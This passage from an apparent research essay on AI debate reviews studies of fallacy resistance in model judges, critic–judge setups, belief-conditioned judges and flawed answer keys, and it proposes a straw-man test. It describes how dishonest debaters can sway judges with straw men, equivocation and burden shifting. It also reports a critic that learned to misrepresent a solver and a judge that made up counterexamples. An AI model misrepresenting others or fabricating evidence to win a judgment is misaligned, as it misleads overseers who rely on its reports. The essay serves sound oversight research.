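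For each question, DeepSeek-R1 invented facts in favour of a wrong answer. Other models combined these with true facts from Wikipedia to write persuasive arguments, using ten different fallacies. A checking model, which agreed with a panel of five experts over 95% of the time, sent back any argument that lacked the intended fallacy. The test itself has three steps:

1. The target model answers the question, and the test continues only if it is right.
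2. It then sees the wrong answer stated without any argument. If it accepts this, the researchers drop the question.
3. It faces up to three rounds of fallacious argument and answers the question again after each round.

Resistance is the share of the remaining questions on which the model doesn't end up with the wrong answer. Saying that it is unsure counts as resisting. These are averages over the benchmark's four sets of questions, after three rounds:

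| Model | Straw man | Red herring | All ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 69% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45% | 82% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57% | 89% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 59% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 91% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 95% | 89% |

Straw men were more effective than the average fallacy against every model, and red herrings were less effective. The red herring result conflicts with Shen and colleagues' conclusion that models are especially vulnerable to fallacies of "distraction and distortion", a group in which they include red herrings. Equivocation, which shifts the meaning of a word, was among the most effective fallacies against the Llama models, and the largest of them resisted it only 29% of the time. Model judges may therefore also struggle with claims that have two meanings, which caused problems in OpenAI's human debates.

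The invented facts make the overall level of resistance hard to interpret. A model may change its answer because it believes the false evidence, whether or not the argument is fallacious. The second step doesn't rule this out, because it presents the wrong answer without the evidence. Shen and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the fallacy by adding arguments that use the same invented facts without one. The differences between fallacies are more informative, since all ten types draw on the same material.

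LoFa's straw men also differ from those in a debate. The researchers wrote the arguments before the test, so a straw man can't distort anything the target said. It has to attack an imagined defender of the right answer. A judge in an AI debate could compare the distortion with the opponent's real words, which should make the task easier.

Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to straw men the most, by about 13 points on one set of questions, but slightly lowered its resistance to appeals to authority. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and reasoning models were harder to persuade, so current models would probably do better than those in the table.

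LoFa may also exaggerate how easily a fallacy sways a judge, because a judge observes the argument rather than being its target. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), all models were more resistant to persuasion when asked to take an observer's perspective, though the effect depended on the type of argument. The same study found that models give more weight than people do to credibility signals and overlap in topic, and a dishonest debater can easily stay on topic.

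### Asked and unasked

Shen and colleagues describe models as competent at identifying flawed reasoning, but LoFa doesn't test the targets on this, so it can't show whether a model that gave in to a straw man would have recognized it.

Suppose a judge model sees 100 debates with one straw man each. When asked whether each debate contains a straw man, it recognizes 80 of the straw men. In a separate run without that question, the straw man changes its verdict in 15 debates. If those 15 are all among the 20 it can't recognize, the judge needs to get better at finding straw men. If they are among the other 80, it has the ability but doesn't use it, and asking the question before the verdict might be enough. Step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 resist more straw men without further training, which suggests that some failures are of this second kind.

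Liu and colleagues' detective debates can't settle this either, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed a model judge.

### Judges that check the critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined how model judges handle a critic's claims. In the debate condition, one model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of it, acting as critic, says whether it agrees with the solution. The two then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the judge hears only from the solver. The judge can see the problem and the solution in both conditions.

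The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the code through an example. The gains in the table are point differences in the judge's macro-F1.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
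| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critic to rely on. The study had only five pairings, and both conditions failed together, so it can't show how much each condition matters.

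The drop in checking matters for straw men because a judge can expose them by looking up the opponent's words. A judge that only summarizes the patch debate may write that B disputes A's claim of perfect reliability, and so repeat the straw man in its verdict. This is an inference, because Elasky and colleagues didn't plant any straw men.

Their critics also had little reason to use a straw man. A critic could simply agree with a correct solution, and when critics erred, they mostly approved wrong solutions rather than inventing faults. A reply in the online discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about this work, concedes that the format isn't adversarial. This may explain why rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94–99% of the time. By contrast, Kenton and colleagues'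 critic learned to misrepresent the solver, and a rebuttal did help a weakened judge in that setting.

In some programming debates, both debaters correctly endorsed the solution, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge rejected it because of a counterexample that the judge had made up, often with arithmetic errors. Its prompt contained instructions to check an example, distrust the solver's defence of its own work, reject a solution only if some specific input makes it fail, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The last two put the burden of proof on whoever says that the solution is wrong.

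Removing all four instructions raised this judge's macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy and from 0.83 to 0.85 in debate, so debate's advantage shrank to 7.3 points. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's score in debate from 0.79 to 0.73, partly because the model produced more verdicts in the wrong format. The researchers removed the instructions together, so these results don't show the effect of the burden of proof alone, but a burden of proof offers little protection if the judge can meet it with evidence it invented.

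### Judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues used a more adversarial setup, in which one debater had to defend a false statement. Besides the judges described at the start, they tested four models that could not search for the answer or read a hidden source. After the debate, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 92.9% to 96.0%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. None of these changes was statistically significant.

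The title of their paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, refers to improvement, but all five commercial models were still more accurate after the debate than the human judges, who finished at 57.6%. The human judges were split about evenly between right and wrong general beliefs about the topic, which left more room for correction.

To create similar errors in models, the researchers told some judges to hold a false general view. With a false view, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. With a true view, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Debate seems to have strengthened whichever view the judge started with. However, the researchers also told the judge to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues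 acknowledge that the models may have interpreted these instructions as conflicting, so a judge that ignored a good refutation may only have been playing its assigned role.

The debate rules required each debater to follow one coherent line of argument, to prevent the two sides from using ambiguous wording to converge on the same position. This makes the verdicts easier to interpret but removes one of the main ways to evade.

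### Why the results differ

Gemini 3 Flash was a judge in both 2026 studies. It could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, and debate improved its verdicts on them by 14 points compared with consultancy. It was already right on 93% of the factual statements, so debate couldn't add much. Carro and colleagues similarly explain that model judges benefited from Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates because the judges couldn't have known the answers beforehand.

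Debate also helps a stronger judge less. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with a model as strong as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points. The stronger judge did much better in consultancy, while the scores after debate hardly changed.

The studies also use different comparisons. Elasky and colleagues mainly compare debate with consultancy, while Carro and colleagues compare a judge's answers before and after debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after consultancy too, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate looks harmful compared with the judge's initial answers but no worse than consultancy. The choice of comparison can't fully explain the studies' different results, because the Qwen3.5-35B judge also did much better after debate (0.83) than when it saw only the solution (0.66).

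Assigning sides to debaters may also matter. A judge with the right answer gains little from hearing a strong model argue against it, whereas Elasky and colleagues' critics usually objected only when they believed something was wrong. Elasky and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide to what an honest critic can contribute than to what a judge faces when someone is trying to mislead it, which Carro and colleagues' results reflect more closely.

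How researchers induce beliefs in model judges could also affect the judges' accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also studied debate between models before judges with different prior beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, model judges with personas were more accurate than people in that study, while their own belief-conditioned judges were close to human accuracy. They suggest that their instructions may have overridden more of what the models knew.

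Finally, the answer key can be wrong. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. In the programming debates, they traced many of the apparent errors to the benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both end dates, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the benchmark's test required nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge accepted this, so the benchmark counted the judge as wrong. A later audit flagged problems in 646 of the benchmark's 1,140 tasks. Such errors would also spoil a study of unfair argument, because they can make an honest debater look dishonest.

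### Putting a straw man in front of the judge

None of these studies tests whether a model judge can point out straw men or burden shifting while two debaters are trying to win. A direct test could use the paired examples suggested for training a classifier. Both versions of a pair would contain the same attack by B on the claim that the patch can never fail, but A would have made that claim only in the second version.

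A judge that checks the record should favour B more in the second version. If B wins 60% of the debates in both versions, the judge is probably not using the difference. The researchers could then show the same transcripts to fresh copies of the judge and ask whether B described A's position fairly. Comparing these answers with the verdicts would separate judges that can't recognize the straw man from judges that recognize it but don't act on it. From the version with the fair rebuttal, the researchers could measure how often judges report a straw man when there isn't one.

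The same method would work for burden shifting. B could ask A for evidence that the patch is ready, either after naming a fault or without naming one. The request would be the same in both versions, so a judge could tell them apart only by checking whether B had given a reason for its own claim.
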